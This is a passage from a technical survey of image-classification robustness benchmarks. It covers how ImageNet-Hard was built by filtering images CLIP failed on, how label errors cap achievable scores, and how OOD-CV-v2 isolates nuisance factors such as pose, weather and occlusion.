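Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found a similar problem with a newer relabelling of ImageNet. Guo tried the 324 crops on the photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong with the ordinary central crop. At least one crop produced the original label for 90% of the photographs where that label was correct and 78% of those where it was wrong. In the mislabelled photographs, the crop presumably framed a similar-looking object.

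A network that matches an image's label in only one of 324 crops may not have recognized the image at all. Failure in all 324 is much more informative, because the network had many chances to match the label, including by luck, and never did. ImageNet-Hard uses only the images that failed in every crop.

### Centre bias in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet

Taesiri and colleagues also computed ResNet-50's upper-bound accuracy separately for each of the nine positions in the zoom grid. The worst position was one to five points behind the centre on ImageNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but about 25 points behind on ImageNet-A and about 23 on ObjectNet. Objects in these last two sets tend to sit in the middle of the frame, with clutter around them. In ObjectNet, this is probably because workers took the pictures with phones, in tall formats such as 9:16, so the outer parts of the frame often miss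 the object.

Exploiting this bias doesn't require knowing the answers. Enlarging each ImageNet-A picture and cropping its centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. Part of that gain is an artefact, because ResNet-50 was used to filter the set and any new view can change its answer on pictures it narrowly misclassified. But ViT-B/32, which was not used in the filtering, also rose from 9.64% to 24.69% when Taesiri and colleagues took its most confident answer over a set of zoomed-in crops.

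In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) gave earlier evidence that framing mattered. They noticed that objects in ImageNet-A fill much less of the frame than those in ImageNet, especially in classes such as red fox. They used an object detector to propose the 20 regions of each picture most likely to contain an object, classified each region with EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, and kept the most confident answers. Accuracy rose from 38.09% to 45.74%, and from 44.70% to 53.95% for a version of the same network with more robust training. Using larger input images also helped every classifier they tried.

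Zooming removes an object's surroundings and also enlarges the object. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) reports an experiment that kept only the foreground of each ImageNet-A picture, without enlarging it. This raised the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 by 2.8 points, much less than the 14.5 points from zooming to the centre. The comparison is rough, because an object cut out on a blank background is itself an unusual picture, but it suggests that the size of the object matters more than the clutter around it.

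Framing was only part of the difficulty. An accuracy of 14.58% for a ResNet-50 on a 200-class test is very poor. Li and colleagues also cropped the objects in ImageNet-A by hand, and classifiers were still far behind skilled human annotators on the cropped set, ImageNet-A-Plus. On ObjectNet, zooming without labels helped less than the 23-point centre bias might suggest. Averaging over zoomed-in crops raised ViT-B/32's accuracy by three points and lowered ResNet-50's by two.

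CLIP behaves differently from the networks trained on ImageNet. Zooming towards the centre or away from it lowered CLIP's accuracy on both sets. Taesiri and colleagues think that CLIP may find the right region without help, though they note that it seems to need some background and struggles with tightly cropped objects. Framing still affects CLIP's accuracy. Combining its predictions on ten standard crops raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 71.28% to 78.25%, which removed about a quarter of its errors there without any change to the model.

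### How the leftovers became ImageNet-Hard

CLIP correctly labelled nearly all of ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R when the pictures were cropped favourably, so Taesiri and colleagues concluded that these older sets no longer challenged models trained on web-scale data. They ran CLIP ViT-L/14 on 324 crops of every picture in ImageNet, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, and kept the pictures that it never labelled correctly.

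The published version of ImageNet-C crops each photograph before adding the corruption, which sometimes cuts the object out. For this reason, 19 types of corruption were applied to the full-size photographs instead. Six varied types on which CLIP did worst (impulse noise, frost, fog, snow, brightness and zoom blur) were selected, and those pictures were put through the same 324-crop filter.

| Step | Images removed | Images left |
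|---|---|---|
| Keep what CLIP gets wrong in all 324 crops | – | 13,925 |
| Delete obviously unanswerable pictures, such as an all-black one labelled "great white shark" | 295 | 13,630 |
| Delete pictures whose labels reviewers rejected | 2,280 | 11,350 |
| Delete pictures in overlapping classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses" | 370 | 10,980 |

In the third step, the first author looked through all the pictures and flagged 3,133 as doubtful. Three students then judged every flagged picture, and 38 others each judged 50 chosen at random. A picture stayed if all three students in the first group accepted its label. It also stayed if two of the three accepted it, at least one student in the second group had seen it, and everyone in that group who had seen it agreed. The 38 students made only 1,900 judgments, so by chance more than half of the flagged pictures would have had no reviewer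 from the second group. Any of those that only two of the first three students accepted were removed.

The review was strict with doubtful pictures, but no one else checked the pictures that the first author didn't flag. Taesiri and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of the remaining labels are unreliable.

The finished set contains very few pictures from ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the two hard sets that CLIP had mastered. Guo counts 5,890 pictures from ImageNet, a little over half of the total. A random sample of 600 pictures from the whole set included 180 sketches and 77 pictures from ObjectNet, but only eight from ImageNet-R and six from ImageNet-A.

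In the zoom study, CLIP failed on all 324 crops for only 1.2% of the 50,000 clean ImageNet test photographs, or about 600, under the same scoring that ImageNet-Hard uses. Most of the 5,890 images in ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet half must therefore be corrupted copies. Guo classed most of them as unchanged originals, but did so by comparing 32 × 32 pixel thumbnails, which probably hide fine noise and even brightening. If that is right, ImageNet-Hard is largely a test of corrupted photographs and line drawings, with some household objects from ObjectNet.

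### Scores at release

The scores below are top-1 accuracy in per cent. Each model uses its ordinary preprocessing, so it gets one crop rather than 324. OpenCLIP is an open-source family of models trained the same way as CLIP.

| Model | Input size (pixels) | ImageNet-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 224 | 1.86 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 336 | 2.02 |
| AlexNet | 224 | 7.34 |
| ResNet-50 | 224 | 14.74 |
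| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 224 | 15.60 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | 224 | 15.93 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 224 | 16.57 |
| ViT-B/32 (trained on ImageNet) | 224 | 18.52 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 600 | 23.20 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 800 | 39.00 |

CLIP ViT-L/14 was the only surrogate model for ImageNet-Hard, so its score had to be close to zero. It now gets 204 images right, probably because ordinary preprocessing differs slightly from the zoom grid. CLIP at 336 pixels is the same model trained further, so it makes most of the same mistakes, and its 2.02% isn't independent evidence of difficulty either.

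For every other model, the score is the share of CLIP's persistent failures that the model solves. ResNet-50 solves one in seven of them, even though CLIP is much better on most tests, so CLIP's remaining failures can't all be pictures that are hard for any network.

As on ImageNet-D, the filter seems to have penalised models similar to CLIP. All 68 OpenCLIP models scored below 16%, and 48 of them scored below AlexNet. Many of the 48 are small or were trained on little data, but one is a ViT-B/16 trained on two billion image-text pairs, which scored 7.18% despite being far more accurate than AlexNet on ordinary photographs. One reason may be that networks trained on ImageNet labels have learned how the annotators used each class name, whereas models that match pictures to text must rely on the name's ordinary meaning. Where the two differ, CLIP fails, so the picture enters the set, and OpenCLIP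 models tend to fail on it as well. That would put web-trained models at a disadvantage for reasons that have little to do with vision.

Training data made a clear difference within the OpenCLIP family. A ViT-L/14 scored 8.83% after training on 400 million pairs and 10.13% after two billion. The same architecture scored 15.60% after training on DataComp, a smaller collection of about 1.4 billion pairs filtered from a pool of 12.8 billion.

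The models with the largest inputs score highest, and Taesiri and colleagues point to a trend in favour of resolution. A higher resolution should help with small objects, which may shrink to a few pixels in a 224-pixel input. But of the three EfficientNets, EfficientNet-L2 is also the largest network, and its developers trained it using hundreds of millions of extra unlabelled images. Models that differ only in resolution score almost the same. One OpenCLIP network, ConvNeXt-Base, scored 5.57% at its usual input size and 5.50% when trained on the same data at 320 pixels.

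Taesiri and colleagues enlarged the whole set to 4K with GigaGAN, an image generator that generates plausible fine detail, and then shrank the pictures to each model's input size. Every model lost accuracy, and EfficientNet-L2 fell from 39.00% to 28.42%. Generated detail can't replace what the camera didn't capture, and it may have introduced false cues.

EfficientNet-L2 scores 88.4% on ordinary ImageNet and 49 points lower on ImageNet-Hard. Like the builders of ImageNet-D, Taesiri and colleagues did not measure how far models fall short of people. By late 2026, the best of the 103 classifiers Guo tested reached 62.5% on the ImageNet half.

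### What a leftover doesn't explain

Taesiri and colleagues sorted the errors of EfficientNet-L2, the best model when the benchmark was released, by having the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo classify each pair of correct and predicted labels as related or unrelated. GPT-3.5 Turbo classified 39.4% of the errors as confusions between related classes, such as a bucket and a barrel or two species of fish. It classified the other 60.6% as confusions between unrelated classes, such as a cloak and a jigsaw puzzle or a llama and a plectrum. Across the whole benchmark, 39% of EfficientNet-L2's answers were correct, 24% were related confusions and 37% were unrelated ones.

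The large share of unrelated confusions doesn't establish that the model badly misperceives many of the pictures, because GPT-3.5 Turbo saw only the two names and not the picture. If a photograph labelled "cloak" also contains a jigsaw puzzle and the model answers "jigsaw puzzle", it correctly describes something in the picture, but its answer is still classed among the worst errors. Some of the related confusions may also be cases where the model is right and the label is wrong, as Taesiri and colleagues acknowledge.

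The few ImageNet pictures that no ImageNet-trained network solved in any crop, about 0.39% of the total, show how mixed the leftovers are. Taesiri and colleagues describe four groups:

- pictures that are too dark, blurred or obstructed to classify
- objects in a rare form or pose
- illusions, such as a shadow that looks like a staircase
- scenes with several objects, not all of which are on the list of accepted labels

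Only the errors on rare forms and illusions are clearly failures of recognition. Nobody could be sure of the right answer for the darkest pictures, and the errors on crowded scenes are partly due to the labels. A model with errors spread across all four groups gets the same score as one with an equal number of errors on rare poses alone, although the remedies would be quite different.

ObjectNet and ImageNet-C define difficulty by its cause instead. ImageNet-C, for example, adds a known amount of fog to a photograph that a model classified correctly without it, so any new error must come from the fog. However, the chosen cause may not make strong models fail, as with most of the unusual backgrounds in the unfiltered pool of ImageNet-D. A set of pictures left over from earlier tests is certain to include some that a strong model gets wrong, but it does not come with an explanation of the errors.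 Guo points out that such a set also does not separate hard pictures from mislabelled ones.

Merging the sets discarded information that the builders had. Taesiri and colleagues publish each picture with its accepted labels and the name of its source set, but not the reason it is hard. ImageNet-C doesn't appear among the sources in Guo's sample, so the corrupted copies apparently carry the plain ImageNet tag. A researcher who wants to know whether a model failed because of fog, zoom blur or an odd pose has to inspect the pictures.

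## Wrong and ambiguous labels as a limit on the score

Some of the remaining images are hard only because their labels are wrong. One ImageNet photograph of a suspension bridge is labelled "pier", so a model that recognises the bridge is marked wrong. The *score ceiling* of a test is the highest accuracy a perfect recogniser could reach, given the test's wrong or ambiguous labels. A score of 60% leaves a lot of room for improvement if the ceiling is 98%, but very little if it is 65%.

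### How a label can cost a perfect recogniser the point

Four faults lower the ceiling. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, give ImageNet examples of each:

- A wrong label names something that isn't in the picture. Some cases take real work to find. A snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" turned out to be a sidewinder, which looks almost identical, once annotators had traced the photograph to a biologist in Utah.
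- Several objects share a picture, and the label names only one of them. A photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a phone, a T-shirt and three other ImageNet classes. The label usually reflects the search term that found the picture.
- Two classes mean the same thing, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer". A perfect recogniser can only toss a coin.
- The picture holds too little information. White cream on somebody's skin could be sunscreen or body paint, and only the background suggests which.

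A scoring rule that accepts every valid class can recover the points lost to synonyms and to pictures that show several objects. Wrong labels need replacing, and no scoring rule can help when the picture doesn't contain the answer.

Researchers have checked ImageNet's labels several times. In *Are We Done with ImageNet?*, Beyer and colleagues (2020) asked people to accept or reject classes that a set of models had proposed for each test photograph. Taesiri and colleagues later used the resulting ReaL labels in their zoom study. In *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?*, Vasudevan and colleagues (2022) examined the mistakes that the best models still made. According to Guo's summary, about half were not real mistakes.

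Volkov and colleagues relabeled the photographs from scratch, with seven trained annotators drawing a box around every object that stands out at first sight and belongs to one of the 1,000 classes. Judged by the new labels, about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including those on the 3.8% of photographs that show no ImageNet class. A third of the photographs have multiple valid labels, compared with 11% to 22% in earlier efforts.

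These counts give a rough ceiling for ImageNet itself. A perfect recogniser would score 88% if it always named the object the original annotators had in mind, and about 69% if it named one of the valid classes at random.

Models can score higher than this, so the word "ceiling" is slightly misleading. EVA-02, one of the strongest networks trained on ImageNet labels, scores 91.3% on the photographs that contain at least one ImageNet class. A perfect recogniser that also knew what the annotators had in mind would score 91.4% there. EVA-02 makes many mistakes, but it has also learned to repeat some of the errors in the labels, and those answers count as correct.

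### Why hard sets collect label errors

Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs have a wrong label, and a model correctly labels 95% of the other 950. The scorer marks it wrong on about 47 of the 950 and on all 50 mislabelled photographs, where the model presumably names what is really there. Roughly half of its 97 or so apparent mistakes are therefore label errors, although only 5% of the labels are wrong. If a benchmark builder keeps only these 97 photographs, a perfect recogniser will score about 49% on the new test.

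As a model improves, label errors make up a larger share of its apparent mistakes. A model that is right about 99% of the 950 correctly labeled images has about 60 apparent mistakes, and 84% of them are label errors.

The general rule, in Guo's notation, is

θ = π · c / f

where π is the share of wrong labels in the pool, c is the share of mislabelled images that survive the filter, f is the share of all images that survive, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the survivors. In the first example, θ = 0.05 × 1 / 0.0975 = 0.51. The filter concentrates bad labels whenever c is larger than f.

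In real data c is less than 1, because a typical ImageNet classifier repeats the wrong label on nearly half of the mislabelled photographs. The effect is still large. Guo ran 482 filters on ImageNet's test photographs and counted the wrong labels using Volkov and colleagues' new annotations, leaving out photographs on which the annotators were unsure. Of the remaining photographs, 11.1% have a wrong label. The share rises to 28% when the filter keeps only the photographs that one ResNet-50 gets wrong.

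The strictest filter keeps only the photographs that all 66 classifiers get wrong, and 61% of the 1,833 photographs it keeps are mislabelled. Another 26% are correctly labelled but show several objects. Only 11% show a single, correctly labelled object, which is what a benchmark builder wants. The filter keeps about 21% of the mislabelled photographs and less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

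Some of the photographs that models get wrong are correctly labelled but hard. Guo took the 5,735 photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers get wrong and kept the 444 that are correctly labelled pictures of a single object according to both ReaL and the new annotations. On average, 36 other models score 22% on all 5,735, 44% on the 444 and 79% on ImageNet as a whole.

### The ceiling of ImageNet-Hard

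ImageNet-Hard kept only the pictures that CLIP got wrong in all 324 attempts, so it was likely to have a high share of bad labels. Taesiri and colleagues deleted 2,280 pictures after human review but kept some synonymous labels, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer".

They estimate that 14.7% of the remaining labels are unreliable, which implies a maximum score of about 85% if a perfect recogniser loses the point for every bad label. But they mention only a manual inspection, without giving its size or criteria, and their datasheet for the dataset lists no known errors.

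Guo's audit implies a much lower limit on the score. For the ImageNet half, Guo matched the pictures to their originals and looked up the new annotations. The other half, which includes sketches and ObjectNet photographs, has no such annotations, so one volunteer judged 200 of its pictures without seeing any model's answer and reached a decision on 143.

| Part of ImageNet-Hard | Wrong labels (95% interval) | Implied ceiling |
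|---|---|---|
| Whole set, builders' estimate | 14.7% | 85% |
| ImageNet half (5,464 pictures) | 32% (31–34%) | 68% |
| Other sources (143 pictures) | 41% (33–48%) | 59% |
| Whole set, weighted by size | 36% (32–40%) | 64% |
| Whole set, corrected for errors that the volunteer missed | 44% (36–59%) | 56% |

The intervals cover only sampling error, and the judgments are also uncertain. On control photographs with known answers, the volunteer accepted 4 of 14 wrong labels. For 14% of ImageNet's test photographs, ReaL and the new annotations disagree about whether the original label is right. They agree that 3,008 labels are wrong, but each also rejects thousands that the other accepts.

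A ceiling of about 55% to 70% fits these results best, and 85% looks too high. Even the lower figures may be too high, because Guo counts a crowded picture as correctly labelled if the labelled object appears anywhere in it. For 93% of the matched pictures, ImageNet-Hard accepts only the original label, so a model that names another object in the scene gets no credit.

The best of Guo's 103 classifiers scores 62.5% on the ImageNet half, where the implied ceiling is 68%. This doesn't mean it has almost solved that half, because it also matched the original label on 51% of the 697 pictures in which the new annotators found no ImageNet class. Either it has learned the original annotators' labeling habits, or the new annotators were too strict.

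Guo therefore rescored the pictures that do contain an ImageNet class, accepting only the new labels. The model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to just 65.3%. A quarter of its errors became correct answers, but 13% of its correct answers became errors because the old labels had named classes that aren't in the picture. The model still misclassifies about a third of these pictures. The ranking of the models also changed little, and none of the top ten moved by more than two places.

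Correcting the labels changes the comparison between types of model. On average, 22 zero-shot models score 3.7 points below the accuracy predicted from ImageNet-trained classifiers of equal ImageNet accuracy when graded on the original ImageNet-Hard labels, but 2.1 points above it on the corrected ones. On the ImageNet half alone, where people made all the corrections, their shortfall shrinks from 12.5 points to 8.4. Wrong labels therefore explain part of the disadvantage of CLIP-like models on ImageNet-Hard, though probably not all of it.

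### Audits of ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNet-D

Guo's volunteer also judged 200 pictures from ImageNet-A. Of the 140 that the volunteer could decide, 10% had a wrong label, with an interval of 5% to 16%. That share is no higher than in ImageNet as a whole, probably because graduate students picked the final ImageNet-A pictures by hand. An error rate of 10% puts the ceiling on accuracy at about 90%, but the best encoder already scores 92.6%. The volunteer marked the other 60 pictures "unclear", so the share of wrong labels among all 200 could be anywhere from 7%, if all 60 labels are right, to 37%, if all are wrong.

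Volkov and colleagues estimated label errors without human judges. They took the pictures on which GPT-5.4 and a SigLIP 2 model agree and measured how often the shared answer contradicts the label. They then subtracted the rate at which the same two models share a wrong answer on ImageNet, measured with the new labels, and used the difference as a lower bound on label errors.

| Test set | Pictures on which the two models agree | Shared answer contradicts the label | Same rate on ImageNet | Estimated label errors |
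|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 3,541 of 7,500 | 14.8% | 2.6% | 433 (5.8% of the set) |
| ObjectNet | 11,916 of 18,574 | 9.0% | 5.3% | 436 (2.3% of the set) |

The bound holds only if two models are no more likely to make the same mistake on these pictures than on ImageNet. That is doubtful for ImageNet-A, which consists of pictures that a network misclassified.

ObjectNet's labels rarely name the wrong object, because the builders told each worker which object to photograph. But a picture can still show too little to identify the object. Of the 32 ObjectNet pictures within ImageNet-Hard that Guo's volunteer could decide, 66% seemed mislabelled. Guo suggests that some of them may show an object that nobody could recognise. The 66% figure applies only to ObjectNet's hardest pictures.

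There seems to be no independent audit of ImageNet-D. Guo ran its four-model filter on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and 41% of the photographs that passed had a wrong label. The result supports the earlier suspicion about the filtered photographs that Zhang and colleagues found harder than ImageNet-D's generated pictures. It doesn't measure the errors in ImageNet-D itself, since its labels come from prompts and people checked the pictures afterwards.

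### Which models gain from corrected labels

The new labels also affect how different kinds of model compare on ordinary ImageNet. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues measured this on ReGT, an earlier re-annotation by the same group of 625 classes and 31,250 photographs. They left out most wild animals because non-experts can't label them reliably.

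| Valid classes in the photograph | Is the original label among them? | Photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | 16,177 | 51.8% |
| One | No | 1,894 | 6.1% |
| Several | Yes | 10,756 | 34.4% |
| Several | No | 1,078 | 3.5% |
| None | – | 1,345 | 4.3% |

About 38% of the photographs have several valid labels. In 9.6%, the annotators found at least one ImageNet class but not the one in the original label.

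Kisel and colleagues scored an answer as correct if it matched any valid label or a synonym. The next table gives accuracy in per cent. For the multimodal language models, it uses the better of two answer formats. The last two columns are calculated from the published share of photographs that each model gets right under both sets of labels.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | Change | Newly right | No longer right |
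|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | 37.1 | 47.9 | +10.8 | 12.2 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4 | 82.4 | +6.0 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| SigLIP 2 g-opt | 84.1 | 87.1 | +3.0 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 88.2 | 88.9 | +0.7 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| EVA-02 | 90.1 | 90.0 | −0.1 | 5.7 | 5.8 |

A model gains a point when its answer matches only the new labels, for example because it named another object in the picture. It loses a point when its answer matches an original label that the annotators later rejected. EVA-02 gains as many points as it loses.

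Every loss comes from the 2,972 photographs whose original label is not among the new ones. EVA-02 gave the rejected label on about 61% of them, GPT-4o on 38% and PaliGemma 2 on 14%. EVA-02 learned from ImageNet's training labels, which have many of the same quirks as the test labels. The class "tiger cat", for instance, contains tabby cats, oncillas and tigers, and a network trained on them learns to use the name just as loosely. PaliGemma 2 also gains the most because it starts with the most errors, so the new labels can count more of them as correct.

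Part of the gain comes from the scoring rule. Kisel and colleagues counted any answer as correct on the 1,345 photographs with no valid class, which can raise a score by up to 4.3 points. When Volkov and colleagues left such photographs out and used all 1,000 classes, the pattern remained, with GPT-5.4 gaining 5.1 points, Qwen3-VL 6.1 and EVA-02 0.05.

Accepting any of several labels also makes the test easier. To undo this, Volkov and colleagues cut out 38,628 regions that each contain exactly one annotated object. EVA-02 leads SigLIP 2 g-opt by 2.4 points on whole photographs, but on these regions it scores 77.8% against SigLIP 2's 78.9%. EVA-02 may have depended on guessing which object the annotators meant, or the cropped regions may just look less like the pictures it trained on.

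### When models help to write the labels

Annotators who must remember 1,000 classes miss some that apply, so in both re-annotations they were shown labels suggested by models. The suggestions help them find missing labels, but could also bias the labels in favour of the models that the benchmark will later score.

Kisel and colleagues ran a second annotation pass on the 2,972 photographs whose new labels did not include the original one, according to the supplement to *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026). For each photograph, annotators saw the original label, the new labels, SigLIP 2's answer and GPT-4o's answer in random order, without their sources. GPT-4o had given a valid answer that disagreed with the new labels on about half of the photographs. The annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own in 52.6% of these cases when there was one new label,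 and in 49.5% when there were several.

GPT-4o's accuracy on the 2,972 photographs rose from 34% to 55% after annotators reviewed its answers and revised the labels. The increase is good evidence that the first pass of labeling contained errors, and the annotators also rejected many of GPT-4o's answers. But it isn't clear how much of the increase comes from GPT-4o being right and how much from annotators accepting a plausible suggestion. The annotators weren't told where the suggestions came from, which kept them from deferring to a famous model, but the suggestions could still influence them. Kisel and colleagues don't report a control that would show how often annotators accept a plausible wrong answer.

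The revised labels are therefore a poor basis for comparing GPT-4o with models whose answers the annotators never saw. Volkov and colleagues warn that benchmarks annotated by models may similarly reward agreement with the annotating model rather than ability. Kisel and colleagues calculated GPT-4o's six-point gain in the table above with the first-pass labels, so it does not have this problem, though those labels could still favour the models that supplied the first suggestions.

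Models are also unreliable at finding wrong labels. Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol check the labels in ImageNet-A and counted a label as wrong when both models marked it wrong. This method found only one of the 14 wrong labels that the volunteer had found.

The best check on circularity is a set of 159 photographs, from four classes in the weasel family, that an expert relabelled. The expert rejected 30% of the original labels. Almost all the photographs labelled "black-footed ferret", for example, show domestic ferrets. With the expert's labels, GPT-4o gained 20 points, SigLIP 2 g-opt 24 and EVA-02 only 7. The set is small and covers a notoriously confusing part of ImageNet, but it shows the same pattern as ReGT.

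## Changing one factor at a time in real photographs

Better labels let a researcher count a model's real errors but don't explain them. To identify a cause, the researcher needs pictures that differ from ordinary ones in a single known way. A nuisance factor is *isolated* if it is the only one in the picture that is unlike the training data.

The other factors have to stay the same, because otherwise a drop in accuracy can be blamed on the wrong one. Suppose a classifier gets 90% on ordinary photographs of cars and 70% on photographs of cars in snow. If half of the snowy photographs are also blurred, and the classifier gets 90% on the sharp ones and 50% on the blurred ones, then the blur caused the whole drop.

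### Building OOD-CV-v2

*OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the main test of this kind built from real photographs. It starts from PASCAL3D+, a collection of pictures from ImageNet and the older PASCAL VOC dataset, which labels each object with a class, a bounding box and a 3D pose (its orientation relative to the camera). It keeps ten classes: aeroplane, bicycle, boat, bus, car, chair, dining table, motorbike, sofa and train. "Out-of-distribution" (OOD) always means unlike the 8,532 PASCAL3D+ pictures in the training set.

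For unusual textures, contexts and weather, the builders worked as follows:

1. Search Google and Baidu for a class name plus an odd word, such as "car+hotdog" or "motorbike+batman".
2. Sort the results by factor, and discard pictures with no unusual factor or with several.
3. Mark the class, the bounding box and the pose. For the pose, an annotator picks the 3D computer model that best resembles the object and lines it up with the photograph by marking matching points.
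4. Have at least two other annotators check the result.
5. Remove training pictures that look too much like the unusual ones.

Steps 3 and 4 took about 15 minutes per picture, or roughly 2,000 hours for the 7,983 new pictures. The builders also split PASCAL3D+ so that the test poses and shapes never appear in training.

To create occlusion, where something hides part of the object, the builders cut people, animals and plants out of another dataset, MS-COCO, and pasted them onto PASCAL3D+ photographs instead of searching for photographs of occluded objects. The cutouts covered 40–60% of the object and 20–40% of its surroundings.

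### What each factor costs

Zhao and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on the 8,532 pictures. They cropped every picture to the object's bounding box, so framing matters much less here than in ImageNet-A. The table gives ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy in per cent, with ordinary training and with three kinds of training on altered pictures. Two of the three, style transfer and AugMix, failed to help on ImageNet-D. The third, PixMix, blends training pictures with intricate patterns such as fractals.

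| Unusual factor | Pictures | ResNet-50 | Loss (points) | Style transfer | AugMix | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,887 | 83.9 | – | 81.2 | 84.5 | 85.3 |
| Pose | 1,426 | 76.1 | 7.8 | 75.6 | 76.2 | 76.0 |
| Weather | 1,282 | 71.5 | 12.4 | 69.8 | 74.5 | 75.6 |
| Shape | 2,250 | 68.7 | 15.2 | 65.6 | 68.9 | 69.0 |
| Texture | 1,382 | 67.6 | 16.3 | 68.3 | 67.1 | 67.9 |
| Context | 1,643 | 65.1 | 18.8 | 63.4 | 66.8 | 66.9 |
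| Occlusion | 5,779 | 58.5 | 25.4 | 56.7 | 59.7 | 59.8 |

Occlusion lowers scores the most and pose the least. The paper's text gives the occlusion loss as 15.4 points, which doesn't match its table. The smaller MobileNetV3 loses similar amounts on each factor. Swin-T, a transformer, scores slightly higher than ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures but loses about as much on the unusual ones.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that training on altered pictures helps with changes in appearance (texture, context and weather) but not in geometry (shape and pose). The table's classification results only partly support this. PixMix gains 4.1 points on weather and 1.8 on context, but only 0.3 on texture, no more than on shape. It also gains 1.4 points on ordinary pictures, so weather is the only factor for which it clearly narrows the gap with ordinary pictures.

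The division is much clearer for estimating an object's pose than for classifying it. In pose estimation, AugMix raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points on unusual textures, contexts and weather, but accuracy rose only 0.6 points on unusual shapes and fell 0.4 on unusual poses. NeMo, a pose estimator that uses an explicit 3D model of each class, showed the opposite pattern, beating a ResNet-50 by 8.2 points on unusual shapes and 11.7 on unusual poses, but by at most 1.2 on the three appearance factors. This makes sense, since AugMix changes colours and textures but barely alters the object's geometry.

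### Two unusual factors at once

If two factors harmed a network independently of each other, their losses would simply add up. Write A(0) for accuracy on ordinary pictures, and A(j) and A(k) for accuracy when only factor j or only factor k is unusual. The accuracy with both would then be

A(j, k) = A(j) + A(k) − A(0)

If the accuracy losses from each change added up, ResNet-50 would get 76.1 + 65.1 − 83.9 = 57.3% on objects in an unusual pose and an unusual context, but it got 43.5%. The table gives its measured accuracy for every combination that Zhao and colleagues tried, with the predicted accuracy in brackets.

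| | Texture | Context | Weather | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual shape | 45.7 (52.4) | 44.0 (49.9) | 48.3 (56.3) | 36.7 (43.3) |
| Unusual pose | 47.1 (59.8) | 43.5 (57.3) | 51.4 (63.7) | 40.1 (50.7) |

All eight results are below the prediction, by 6 to 8 points for shape and 11 to 14 for pose. An unusual pose lowers the score by 7.8 points by itself but by 21.6 points when the context is already unusual. One explanation is that the network uses several cues and can still recognise an object when any one of them is missing. It may recognise an overturned car from the road beneath it, but not when the car is also in a swimming pool. If so, the single-factor scores understate how badly a network does when several factors are unusual at once. However, the photographs with two unusual factors are presumably different from those with one, and they may be harder for other reasons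 too.

Occlusion allows a finer test because researchers can choose how much of the object to cover. *Neural Object Volumes for Robust Object Classification*, or *NOVUM* (2023), reports that a ResNet-50 classifies 99.3% of ordinary PASCAL3D+ pictures correctly, and 93.8%, 77.8% and 45.2% at three increasing levels of pasted occlusion. The drop grows with each level, which again fits a network that can lose some of its cues and still classify correctly.

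Kaushik, Kortylewski and Yuille (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to OOD Robustness in Image Classification*, pasted occluders onto photographs that already had an unusual factor, such as odd weather or texture. The methods they compared could adapt to unlabelled photographs with these factors, but never saw an occluded one. Several scored about 84% on the five factors pooled, before occluders were added, but adapting to odd weather or textures evidently gave little protection against occlusion. One of these methods, MIC, fell from 83.7% to 54.0% with 20–40% of the object covered, and to 26.2% with 60–80% covered. The paper's own method, which models the arrangement of an object's parts, fell from 85.0% to 62.0% and then to 50.1%.

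Pasted cut-outs have unnatural edges and cast no shadows, but this is probably a minor problem. Kaushik and colleagues cite earlier work in which such cut-outs affected classifiers much as real occluders do.

### How well the factors are isolated

The builders judged by eye whether a photograph had exactly one unusual factor, and there are good reasons to doubt that this was enough. First, the ranking of the factors changed between versions. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) collected 2,632 unusual pictures for the original benchmark in *OOD-CV*. ResNet-50 lost the most on weather, 16.0 points, and only 6.5 on context, so they inferred that it relied little on an object's surroundings. In the larger version, it loses more on context than on weather. The classes and the type of network stayed the same, but the photographs changed, including the ordinary ones.

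The mix of classes also varies between the sets of pictures. Chairs, dining tables and sofas make up 22% of the ordinary pictures, 51% of the texture pictures and 6% of the weather pictures. Cars make up 8% of the ordinary pictures and 31% of the occluded ones. If furniture is harder to tell apart than vehicles, part of the drop in score on the texture pictures comes from the class mix rather than from texture. Averaging the ten classes with equal weight would remove this problem.

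For the context factor, cropping to the object removes most of the surroundings, yet ResNet-50 still loses 18.8 points. Some of the loss may come from background that remains visible inside the box, for example through the frame of a bicycle. The photographs may also differ from the ordinary ones in some way that nobody recorded.

*CNS-Bench* tested the effect of weather directly, using a ResNet-50 trained on OOD-CV's training pictures. The model classified generated pictures of the same classes, with snow, rain or fog added in steps up to a strength of 3.0. Its accuracy stayed at about 95% up to a strength of 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0, with fog reducing it most. Accuracy never fell as low as on OOD-CV's real weather photographs. The paper suggests that this is because the real photographs also differ in quality, size and noise. Generated pictures may be easier to classify, as they were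 in the unfiltered pool of ImageNet-D, so the test doesn't settle how much of the accuracy loss on real photographs comes from weather.

The networks had also trained on ImageNet, which supplies some of the pictures in PASCAL3D+, so they may have already seen some of the ordinary test pictures. That would inflate the losses for every factor.

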